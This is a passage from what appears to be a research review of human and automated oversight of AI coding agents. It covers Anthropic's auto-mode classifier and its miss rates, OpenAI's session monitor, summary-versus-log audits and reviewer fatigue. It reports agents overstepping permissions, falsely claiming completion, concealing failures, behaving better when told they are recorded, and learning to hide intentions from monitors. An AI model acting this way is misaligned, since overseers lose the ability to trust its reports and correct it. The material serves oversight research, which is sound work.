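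Other detectors have scored better. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) reports scores of 0.88 to 0.94 on a measure that combines the share of bad runs caught with the share of alarms that were right. But half the runs in its test sets were bad. Bad runs are much rarer in ordinary work, so a much larger share of the alarms would be false. *TrajAD* (2026) found that general-purpose language models struggle to tell anomalous runs from normal ones, so they are not an easy substitute.

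### One deletion, from proposal to alert

Claude Code's auto mode combines fixed rules with a language model that classifies actions before they run. Suppose the online shop's developer has typed "move the customers' addresses to the new table". The agent has run its copying script and now proposes a command that deletes the old table. Going by Anthropic's description, this is what would happen:

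1. Fixed rules let through anything that can't change the system, such as reading or searching files, and edits inside the project folder, which version control can undo. The user's own allow-rules also apply, except very broad ones, such as a rule permitting any Python command. None of these covers the deletion, so it goes to the classifier.
2. The classifier receives the developer's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's own explanations or the results that the tools returned.
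3. In a first stage, the classifier answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. It flags the deletion.
4. In a second stage, it reasons about the same material. It compares the command with more than twenty block rules, which cover irreversible loss, sending data outside, weakening security and bypassing review. Then it looks for an exception, and for evidence that the developer authorised the action. "Move" might imply removing the original, but the developer never mentioned deleting a table, and the classifier treats whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorised. It blocks the command.
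5. The agent receives the refusal and the reason for it, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. It could leave the old table alone or ask the developer.

The developer may therefore never hear about the first block. Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval after three consecutive blocks or twenty in a session. If it is running unattended, it stops instead.

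Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It also withholds tool results because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on a test of agents overstepping their instructions.

Under this design, the classifier would probably have allowed the deletion if the shop's developer had typed "move the addresses and then delete the old table". It never receives the tool results, which would show that a few hundred foreign addresses are missing. Anthropic has since given it some facts about the surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it holds unsaved changes that a command would discard. But the classifier mainly judges whether the user authorised an action, so it can still allow a mistake that the user authorised.

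Auto mode has stopped serious actions inside Anthropic. In one case, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control. In another, Claude tried to kill processes on about two thousand computing units and had queued deletions that would have destroyed running training jobs.

### How often auto mode gets it wrong

Anthropic published these results when it introduced auto mode:

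| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from staff sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | Action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Action missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is the most relevant miss rate because it comes from actions agents really attempted, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

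If 0.4% of safe actions are wrongly blocked and errors are independent, a session of 59 safe actions has a 21% chance of at least one wrongful block. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, a thousand actions would produce about 0.8 correct blocks and 4 wrongful ones, so about five blocks in six would be false alarms. This is bearable because the agent usually only has to retry once after a wrongful block. It would be much worse if every block interrupted a person.

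Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Apollo shared the attacks that had worked, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Of these unseen attacks, the classifier now caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its overall miss rate, which includes the attacks Anthropic had worked from, fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unseen attacks is therefore better evidence that the improvement extends to new attacks. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so neither result gives the miss rate for ordinary work.

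Auto mode also scans incoming text for hidden instructions. Trajectory Labs tested such attacks against Claude models running auto mode, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so this result is mostly due to the models' own resistance.

Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval in real use is the hardest result to interpret. In May and June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. The model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant a severity of at least 7 out of 10, comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

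These sessions are not a random sample of what users do. They came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and auto mode was not yet the default, so its users had mostly switched it on themselves or worked for a company that had. They may have had different habits and different tasks. More importantly, the percentages depend on what the pipeline flags. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions and 63 of them caused serious harm, all of which the pipeline flagged:

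| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious harm | 63 | 63 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Serious harm among flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

These made-up numbers reproduce Anthropic's percentages with no difference in safety. This could happen if, for example, blocked commands made the pipeline more likely to flag a session. The bias could also be in the opposite direction and hide a larger benefit. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions were flagged in each mode, so the comparison is only weak evidence for auto mode. The experiment in which the check caught 89% of dangerous commands and human testers caught 13.6% is stronger evidence, because both faced the same commands.

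### OpenAI's monitor and the people behind it

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes how OpenAI monitors the coding agents its own staff use. A model reads each session within 30 minutes of its end, assigns it a category and a severity, and sends suspicious cases to people. Monitoring after the session can't stop a deletion, but the monitor can read the whole session, including the agent's reasoning and the tool results that Anthropic's classifier never receives.

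| | Claude Code's auto mode | OpenAI's internal monitor |
|---|---|---|
| When it checks | Before each action | After each session |
| What it reads | User's messages and tool calls | The full session, including reasoning and tool results |
| Coverage | Actions that fixed rules don't already allow | More than 99.9% of internal coding traffic |
| Error rates on real work | 0.4% of ordinary actions blocked, 17% of 52 harmful ones missed | Miss rate not yet measurable |
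| Who handles an alert | The agent, then the user after repeated blocks | The company's safety and security teams |

The monitor covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. No session in real use reached the highest severity, and about 1,000 sessions triggered moderate alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. That is six or seven a day, few enough for people to investigate each one properly, which a developer facing hundreds of permission prompts cannot do.

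A low number of alerts could mean that agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses a lot. Tarre reports that the monitor caught everything employees had reported, but employees can report only what they noticed. The monitor also scored perfectly on a test with sabotaged code, but OpenAI concedes that the test is easier than real work in several ways. OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses.

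The human review did lead to at least one useful fix. An agent got an "access is denied" error and tried several ways around it before complying. Investigators found that OpenAI's standing instructions had encouraged this, and OpenAI rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

### Comparing the agent's summary with its log

Most overseers read the agent's summary, not the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that a typical summary made four claims and that, on average, summaries referred to only 9.4% of the session's actions. Leaving things out is unavoidable, because a complete summary would be as long as the log. Worryingly, when agents had departed from their plan, their summaries tended to resemble the plan more than the work they had done. Developers who treat the plan as an account of the work, as many of those interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues did,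 would not learn of the departure from such a summary.

To check a summary, a person or a model splits it into separate claims and looks for log entries that support each one. For the claim "All tests pass", the checker looks for an entry in which the agent ran the tests. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a session where an agent made that claim but had only searched the test files. If the shop's agent reports that it copied every address, the log should contain a count of the rows in both tables. Without that count, the claim is unsupported, though the log alone may not show that it is false.

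Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 reports in this way and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. They separately classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them, and 69% of these overstated the success of the work. One agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong place and the user's code change was still incomplete. The tests were real, which makes such claims hard to doubt. Users sent another 4.3 messages on average to deal with a challenged claim.

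In *AgentSWE* (2026), the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. Overseers with little time should therefore check claims of success first. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) would count work as complete only on independently observed evidence, not on the agent's word.

A true claim can also tell the overseer too little. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) describes a report that mentioned an end-to-end test but not what either of its two scripts had checked.

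A model can automate the comparison, but it is easy to get wrong. Yang and colleagues built a detector that follows their list of error types. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were right. Given only a simple request to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were right. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried a smaller model, which judged 67% of a sample of claims supported, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%. They drew no conclusions from its verdicts. An employer should also check a sample by hand before relying on a model, since a lenient checker would give overseers one more reason to trust a bad summary.

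Inaccurate self-reporting may not disappear as agents improve. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions and found inaccurate self-reporting in 23% of the episodes where developers had to correct an agent. These episodes became rarer, but the share that involved inaccurate self-reporting grew. False reports may still have become less frequent, because there were fewer episodes in total.

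### Tasks that cannot be completed

Comparing an agent's summaries with its logs relies on failures that happen to occur. Evaluators can create a failure on purpose by giving the agent an impossible task, which is the equivalent of a planted error. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) explains that a task with no valid solution makes a clean test because any reported success must come from an unintended shortcut.

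Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, describe a way to produce such tasks in bulk. They had three models solve ordinary tasks, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. People checked 283 of the resulting tasks and confirmed that 94% were impossible. Nine models then had to decide, before starting each task, whether it was feasible. They wrongly went ahead in 24% to 74% of cases, depending on the model.

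This measures whether a model recognises an impossible task, not whether it admits a failure afterwards. The test is also imperfect. About 6% of the tasks may have been possible, and Cheng and colleagues found that some models gave the correct answer without the necessary tools, probably because the task was in their training data. An employer should therefore write new impossible tasks and mix them with solvable ones, so that an agent can't do well by refusing everything.

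Tests of this kind have found that agents sometimes conceal failures. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and missing files, and all of them sometimes presented an answer without mentioning the obstacle. The models are more than a year old. The word "deceivers" is also stronger than the test supports, because the paper's definition requires only that the report make the work look more successful than it was.

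Asking agents for a report seems to help reveal shortcuts. In Ghosh's experiment, agents that had taken a shortcut usually didn't mention it unprompted, but all of them disclosed it when asked for a final report. In an earlier pilot, the log alone made nine runs look like false claims of success, although the agent had explained what it did in each one. An employer needs both the log and the report to judge an agent's honesty.

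Telling an agent that it is monitored also changes its behaviour. On 60 impossible tasks, one model took a shortcut 22 times. When Ghosh added the sentence "This session is recorded", that fell to 6. The notice is an easy safeguard to add, but an employer should therefore run test tasks with the same notices the agent gets in its normal work.

### Joining the two records

The action log and the review record are more informative when the employer can match each approval to the action it allowed. The review-time model described earlier measures a request's complexity by its length, but "list the files in this folder" and "delete the old address table" are both one line long. The log shows what each command touches, so the employer can compare review time with the number of records at risk and whether anyone could restore them, and can notice if a reviewer approved the deletion in three seconds.

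The measure of difficulty has to use only what was knowable when the overseer answered. If the employer grades actions by how they turned out, every approval that preceded an accident will look careless.

Employers could also use joined records to test overseers without deceiving them. When the log contradicts a claim in the agent's summary, the employer can see whether the overseer challenged the claim or accepted it. If 37% of reports contain an unfaithful claim and an overseer reads five reports a day, the overseer faces almost two of these natural tests a day, more than the number of planted errors in the earlier example. Natural tests are less reliable than planted errors, because some overseers will get harder tests than others and the detector will sometimes be wrong.

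An employer with both records could also test Mitchell and colleagues' idea that an agent's style may shift as its overseer tires. One way is to calculate a covariance for each overseer i:

cov_i = Σ (F_it − F̄_i)(S_it − S̄_i) / (n_i − 1)

F_it is overseer i's fatigue at time t, S_it is a style score for the agent's output (such as how confident it sounds), n_i is the number of measurements for that overseer, and the bars mark that overseer's averages. Subtracting these averages removes lasting differences between people. Otherwise, someone who is always tired and happens to use a confident-sounding agent would distort the result.

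Here is an invented afternoon with both scores on a five-point scale:

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Confidence of output | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Both averages are 3, the products add up to 6, and the covariance is 6/4 = 1.5. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.95, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the agent had adapted to a tired reader. Several other things change over an afternoon:

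- The work gets closer to completion, and a report on finished work naturally sounds more confident than one on a half-finished job.
- The conversation gets longer, which may change an agent's style whoever is reading.
- People may save easy tasks for when they are tired, and easy tasks produce short, confident reports.
- If the employer infers fatigue from quick approvals, the causation may run backwards, because output that is easy to skim is quick to approve.

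Controlling for the task, its stage and the length of the conversation in a regression would deal with some of this. An experiment would be better. Researchers could give an agent the same half-finished task many times, randomly adding either a tired user's terse messages or a rested user's fuller ones, and have people rate the output without knowing which it was. Nobody appears to have made this comparison yet.

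### When tired approvals become training data

An agent could adapt to tired readers within one conversation by responding to the way those readers write. Mitchell and colleagues are more concerned about training. A tired overseer approves a fluent summary without checking it. The agent's developer counts the approval as a success and trains the next version to produce similar output. The new version writes smoother summaries and simpler plans, which people find even easier to approve without reading.

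Nobody has to intend this. Suppose an agent can write a candid summary that admits what it didn't check, or a smooth one that doesn't, and that people approve them at these invented rates:

| | Candid summary | Smooth summary |
|---|---|---|
| Alert overseer | 80% | 60% |
| Tired overseer | 70% | 95% |

If a share f of reviews comes from tired people, reviewers approve the candid summary at a rate of 0.80 − 0.10f and the smooth one at 0.60 + 0.35f. They approve the smooth summary more often once f exceeds 0.20/0.45, or about 44%. Above that share, training on approvals favours the summary that alert people approve less often.

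The evidence supports parts of this argument. The testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session. People also reward output that pleases them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which chatbots sided with users more often than other people did, and users preferred and trusted the chatbots that did so most. They also cite Sharma and colleagues' study of real Claude conversations, in which users gave favourable ratings to conversations that had left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality.

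There is also evidence that training can teach a model to impress its rater without doing better work, although in these cases the rater was another model. Yang and colleagues describe how, in Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts the results of tool calls learned to insert assurances of success. Its scores from an automated judge rose, but its predictions were no more accurate. In an older project called SALMON, an assistant took to calling its own answers helpful or perfect, until its developers added a principle against it. Persuasive text doesn't always work, though. In another test, fixed persuasive text with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by GPT-4.

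The full loop is a plausible risk, but nobody has yet observed it. Evidence is missing for the middle step, that approvals from tired overseers have made any agent harder to oversee. Companies commonly train models on human feedback, and Anthropic drew its flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data for training. But Anthropic doesn't say whether clicking "approve" on a permission prompt counts as a reward. The growing share of inaccurate self-reports that Tang and colleagues found is consistent with the loop, but also with agents getting better at everything else.

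Mitchell and colleagues would let developers train on approvals only after auditing them against independent measures of oversight quality. Joined records make such audits possible. A developer could then leave out approvals that came faster than anyone could read the request, or give more weight to overseers who catch planted errors. Using an automated monitor as the rater would remove the problem of fatigue, but the agent would still have an incentive to impress the rater. Ghosh cites research in which a monitor was good at catching cheating by reading a model's reasoning, but too much training against the monitor taught the model to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

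## What to do when oversight is weakening

An employer who acts on signs of weak oversight will often be acting on a false alarm, because most sessions contain no lapse and every signal can have an innocent cause. Suppose overseers lapse in 5% of sessions. A detector raises an alarm in 80% of the sessions with a lapse (its sensitivity) and no alarm in 90% of the sessions without one (its specificity). Over 1,000 sessions, it would produce these results:

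| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No lapse | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30%, are correct. The rates are illustrative, and a detector based on review times or gaze could easily do worse.

Whether 30% is good enough depends on the response. Acting on the alarms is worthwhile only if

share of alarms that are right × benefit > share that are wrong × cost

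With these shares, a response is justified only if the good it does after a real lapse is more than 2.4 times the harm, including wasted time, that it does after a false alarm. A five-minute break probably passes this test if it helps at all. The 95 false alarms would take up about eight hours of work, or 12 minutes for each real lapse, which is a small loss if one of those lapses could have made the online shop lose its customers' addresses. A formal warning does not pass, since seven in ten would be undeserved. Even an overseer who never lapses would have an 88% chance of at least one alarm in 20 sessions.

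The employer could wait for a second detector to flag the session before doing anything serious. If that detector were equally accurate and made independent errors, 77% of the sessions flagged by both would contain a lapse, though both would flag only 32 of the 50 lapses. But errors often have a common cause. A developer who knows the database well may answer quickly and open no files, which would set off both a timing alarm and an evidence-seeking alarm. The employer would do better to respond to an alarm with a break or a question, and then have someone read the session's records before making any decision that affects the person's job.

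The detector also misses ten lapses. Changes that apply to everyone, such as better permission prompts or scheduled breaks, don't depend on detecting a lapse, so monitoring is more useful for checking whether these changes work.

### Fewer and better-chosen escalations

The most direct change is to escalate fewer of the agent's actions, that is, to send fewer of them to a person for a decision. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests that a step that only reads something may need no interruption, while one that changes something may need confirmation first. The person also needs a way to judge the request independently of the agent. At the shop, the agent could read the old address table without asking, but its request to delete the table would go to the developer along with row counts taken directly from the database.

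In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the independent researcher Emre Turan models how the number of escalations affects safety. The model gives the probability that a reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly when it is the ℓ-th one they have reviewed:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before they start to tire. After that, reliability falls by a fixed amount, the slope, with each review until it reaches the floor, r_min. With a capacity of 25, a slope of 0.02 and a floor of 0.2, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The chance of catching one is 60% at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

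Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day, and 10 dangerous ones are spread evenly among them. If the reviewer sees all 200, the chance of a miss is zero for the first 25, rises to 80% over the next 40 and stays there for the last 135. The average is

(0 + 16.4 + 135 × 0.8) / 200 ≈ 0.62

so the reviewer misses about 6.2 of the 10. Now suppose an automated guard escalates only the 50 riskiest actions, 8 of them dangerous. The average chance of a miss drops to 0.13, so the reviewer misses about one. The guard has let the other two through, which makes about three in total. The next table adds three more settings, with invented numbers for how well the guard ranks the actions.

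| Actions escalated | Dangerous ones among them | Let through by the guard | Missed by the reviewer | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 25 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 50 | 8 | 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 9 | 1 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 200 | 10 | 0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

Escalating more actions helps up to a point, then does harm. In this model, the harm comes entirely from routine requests that arrive before dangerous ones and use up the reviewer's attention. If the reviewer could go through all 200 actions in the guard's order of risk, they would miss about 2.1 dangerous ones, fewer than in any row of the table. That would work for an end-of-day audit, but not for actions that need an immediate answer.

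Turan ran the model on 125 hand-labelled coding-agent actions chosen to be difficult, including disguised destructive commands and harmless actions that looked alarming. A language model and some fixed rules gave each action a risk score, and a simulated reviewer saw those above a threshold. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the system was safest when it escalated 64% of actions. It then let through 42% of the dangerous actions, compared with 57% when it escalated everything. With a capacity of 50, it was safest when it escalated 72%, letting through 22% of the dangerous actions, compared with 39% when it escalated everything.

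The fatigue curve is an assumption. Given that people tire this way in the model, it is unsurprising that escalating everything turns out worse. Turan acknowledges this and proposes a human study to fit a real curve. Which actions count as "riskiest" is also disputable. When a language model labelled the same actions while playing three different reviewers, a pragmatic one called 87 of them safe and a cautious one only 45.

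The model's least realistic assumption is probably that fresh reviewers never make a mistake. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. If we multiply reliability in the worked example by 0.17 throughout, escalating the 50 riskiest actions misses 8.8 of the 10 dangerous ones, and escalating all 200 misses 9.4. Cutting the number of prompts therefore makes a big difference only if a fresh overseer would catch the danger.

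Cutting routine prompts may also help against attackers. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. With about 250, the attacker did equally well in both cases, so escalating fewer routine actions only makes the attack take longer.

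### Grouped review

Overseers can also review related actions together. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the agent finish a logical unit of work and then present all its changes at once, so the person can see how they fit together. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends organising actions by goals and sub-goals and alerting the user when the agent departs from what the user expected. At the shop, the developer would see "copy the addresses" as one item, with the number of rows copied, before the request to delete the old table. The deletion would still need approval first, since reviewing it afterwards would be too late.

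*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested several ways of presenting an agent's work, in three studies with 12 people each. The agent had used a web browser to answer questions such as how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the second study, participants recognised 65% of the wrong answers when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but only 39% when they saw a flowchart of its steps. They often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. The comparison is rough because each format came with different questions. Participants also took longer with the list.

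The third study compared an improved version of the list with the ordinary log. People judged 77.1% of answers correctly with the new interface and 72.9% without it, a difference of two judgements out of 48. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was higher with the new interface, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The interface's green ticks may have contributed to this, because it ticked a requirement whenever the agent recorded it as met, so a false claim looked like a passed check. Grouped review needs ticks from a source other than the agent.

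Reviewing a plan beforehand seems to help more with preventing problems than with correcting them. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants supervised agents on live websites under four arrangements. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the arrangements built around a plan, but having a plan did not help participants as much in correcting problematic actions once they were visible. Interviews and comments suggested that people intervened when they could tell that their judgement was needed, which a list of controls does not show them.

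### Making people think first

People tend to agree with an AI system's answer if they see it before forming their own. One remedy is to make them decide first. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this reduced overreliance. It also cites research in which time pressure increased or reduced reliance on the AI, depending on the task and on when the pressure began.

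Forming a view before seeing the AI's output is harder with an agent than with a diagnosis. A doctor can read the scan first, but a developer can't assess a script that doesn't exist yet. The developer can still write down in advance what must be true before the old table is deleted, such as both tables having the same number of foreign addresses. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest asking short questions at high-stakes moments, for example "what assumption does this approval rest on?"

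The wording of the question matters because many people who miss an error are already checking something. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that overseers need help noticing when their evidence is too weak for the judgement they are forming. Asking "are you sure?" would do little for someone whose program has just passed an irrelevant test. Asking which test would fail if the agent had ignored refunds might help more, although nobody in that experiment tried it.

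Forced pauses are a simpler way to make people think. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants made 30 decisions with an AI assistant that was right 71% of the time, or 64% in an overconfident version. They gave their own answer first, and the researchers counted how often people who had disagreed with a wrong recommendation then switched to it. Pauses inserted at selected moments reduced this kind of overreliance. Being selective also saves time, since a ten-second pause on each of 200 prompts would take 33 minutes, but only about 8 minutes on the 50 riskiest. People may still resent the pauses, as Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that users can dislike designs that reduce their overreliance.

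### Adapting the help to the person

Forced effort may be wasted on people who already check carefully. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, tested whether software could quickly identify who relies too much on AI and change the help they get. Participants had 20 minutes to choose medicines for fictional aliens by solving logic puzzles. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. The researchers also included probe questions, in which the recommendation was deliberately wrong.

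The first experiment had 147 participants. The researchers labelled the half who most often followed suboptimal recommendations as overreliers. Answers to two probe questions identified which half a participant was in with 92% accuracy, and adding response times or personality questionnaires did not improve this. The figure may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers measured overreliance in the same ten minutes as they showed the probes.

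Two probes are far fewer than the 100 or so planted errors needed to score airport screeners dependably. But sorting people into two groups requires less precision than scoring each person, and the consequences of a mistake were mild, since someone in the wrong group only got less suitable help for the rest of the session.

In the second experiment, 526 participants answered two probes, which took about six minutes on average, and then got one of four kinds of help. The personalised version gave overreliers a recommendation only when the AI was certain. It nearly always showed other participants the recommendation first, but on easy questions where the AI was certain, they had to answer before seeing it. The next table shows how far people's accuracy was above or below the AI's, in percentage points, with half credit for second-best medicines.

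| Kind of help | Overreliers | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | +3 | +5 |
| Recommendation always shown first | −3 | +9 |
| Help designed for the other group | −3 | +8 |
| Random mix | −10 | +9 |

Personalised help improved overreliers' accuracy by six points over the usual practice of always showing the recommendation first. The differences in accuracy for other participants and for everyone combined were not statistically significant. Personalised help also made the other participants slower, at 51 seconds per question compared with 44.

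The gain for overreliers is close to a best case because Swaroop and colleagues treated the AI as uncertain exactly when its recommendation was wrong. The software therefore hid every wrong recommendation from the people most likely to follow it. A real coding agent can be confidently wrong, so hiding its uncertain answers would not hide all the wrong ones.

People who overrelied on the AI did worst under the random mix, which sometimes showed the recommendation first, sometimes made them answer before seeing it and sometimes gave no recommendation. Forcing people to work harder can lower accuracy when the AI is better at the task than they are.

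Early help also seemed to shape people's habits. Among participants who were not overreliers, those with personalised help followed 41% of wrong recommendations in the second half of the session, while those with the random mix followed 18%. Swaroop and colleagues think the mix taught people to verify the AI's suggestions. This was an exploratory analysis of a 20-minute puzzle game, but an employer who adjusts an agent's behaviour to suit each developer should check how the developers' reviewing changes over the following months.

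### Breaks, rotation and a second reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues recommend compulsory breaks to counter fatigue. They also recommend rotating people between tasks and dividing long or high-stakes runs into shifts. They don't give trial results for any of these measures with AI agents. The drop in testers' catch rate over a session is consistent with fatigue, but it doesn't show that a rest would reverse it.

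Turan's model has no term for recovery, so it gives no estimate of how much a break would help the reviewer. If a break restored the reviewer completely, splitting the 50 escalated actions into two blocks of 25 would remove the reviewer's one expected miss, leaving only the two dangerous actions that the guard let through. Any benefit could also be brief. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, attention sharpened after a visible failure but seemed to fade again quickly.

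An employer can test whether shorter sessions help overseers catch more errors without waiting for better research. *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* offers a simple design that compares one long session with several short ones on the same kind of task. The employer could randomly assign overseers to one schedule or the other and plant 100 errors under each. That would be enough to detect a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 80%, but probably not one from 60% to 65%.

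A less obvious drawback of rotation is that the person who takes over doesn't know what the agent has been doing. The plant operators Bainbridge described used to come in early to get a feel for the process, and a developer who takes over a half-finished migration needs similar time. Having each person alternate between working with and without an agent avoids some of this catching up, since they can stay on the same project.

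A second reviewer should start from different evidence than the first, such as the action log or the database itself. Two reviewers who each miss 40% of dangerous actions will both miss only 16% if their errors are independent. But if they read the same misleading summary, they are likely to make the same mistake, and each may assume that the other has looked more carefully. Mitchell and colleagues add that an overseer should not benefit from the approval. At the shop, that would rule out a teammate with the same deadline.

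Whether two people should split the escalated actions or both review all of them can depend on how accurate they are when fresh, so an employer should measure that before deciding. In the worked example with 50 escalated actions, splitting them keeps both people within their capacity, so the system misses only the two that the guard let through. If both review all 50 and make independent errors, it misses about 2.4. These figures assume that fresh reviewers are perfect. If a fresh reviewer catches only 60% and tires at the same proportional rate, splitting misses 5.2 and double review misses 3.9.

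Practice without the agent is meant to prevent the gradual loss of the skills that oversight depends on. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people regularly do the underlying task themselves. The shop's developer, for example, might write one migration script in ten by hand. The proposal rests mostly on Bainbridge's argument that unused skills decay, supported by the finding that advanced programmers fixed more silent defects than beginners. Neither shows how much practice is enough. The benefit would also take months to appear, so a team that judged the practice by its catch rate after two weeks would probably give it up.

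### Restoring attention or moving the decision

These responses mostly try to make people better overseers. Anthropic draws a different lesson from the low catch rates in its own experiment and has moved most routine approvals to an automated check. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have used the check by default, unless the user had chosen otherwise. In October, Anthropic announced it would do the same in most other Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

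Mitchell and colleagues see weak oversight as a product of how companies design agents and organise work. They want developers to treat the needs of human overseers as seriously as the agent's capabilities. They reply to three objections:

- *People will adapt, as they did to search engines.* They respond that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn to supervise them.
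- *Better explanations and logs will solve the problem.* They accept that these would help, but people rarely read explanations in depth, and no interface removes the fatigue of a long session.
- *Better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary.* They argue that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on the approvals of inattentive people could make matters worse.

The reply about search engines is the least convincing, because people may be able to learn to supervise agents even though it is harder. Participants in the silent-defect experiment did improve in their second round.

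The results support Anthropic's position on routine prompts. Even if breaks and rotation had kept testers at their early-session level all day, they would have caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89% for the check, so fatigue explains only a small part of the gap. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners adjust their scrutiny to the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time available, so a quick approval can be a sensible choice. But the commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous, so testers who were adjusting their scrutiny to the risk should have looked harder.

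The same numbers are much weaker evidence of whether people can oversee agents under better conditions. A permission prompt shows one command with little context, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than they reject prompts. The experiment did not test grouped review, questions that make people think before deciding, or a reviewer with no deadline. Dhanorkar and colleagues make a related complaint that most experiments in the field use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of oversight.

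In practice, the two positions overlap. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks for things that don't require human judgement, and written limits on what an agent may do without approval. They differ from Anthropic mainly in giving more attention to the person who makes the remaining decisions. Someone who sees only the occasional high-stakes change has less practice and knows the project less well than someone who has followed the work. Anthropic advises people to review such changes but doesn't say how to keep them prepared to do so. The automated check can't prepare them, since it mainly assesses whether the user authorised an action.

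### More than a human in the loop

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, argue that neither a person nor a better prompt is enough by itself. They divide oversight into knowledge of the system, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour and timely intervention. Companies tend to provide for intervention and sometimes control, because a pause button is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. However, overseers need that account to know when to pause the agent.

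The evidence comes from a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. The researchers noticed the error only when they examined how the agent had reached the result.

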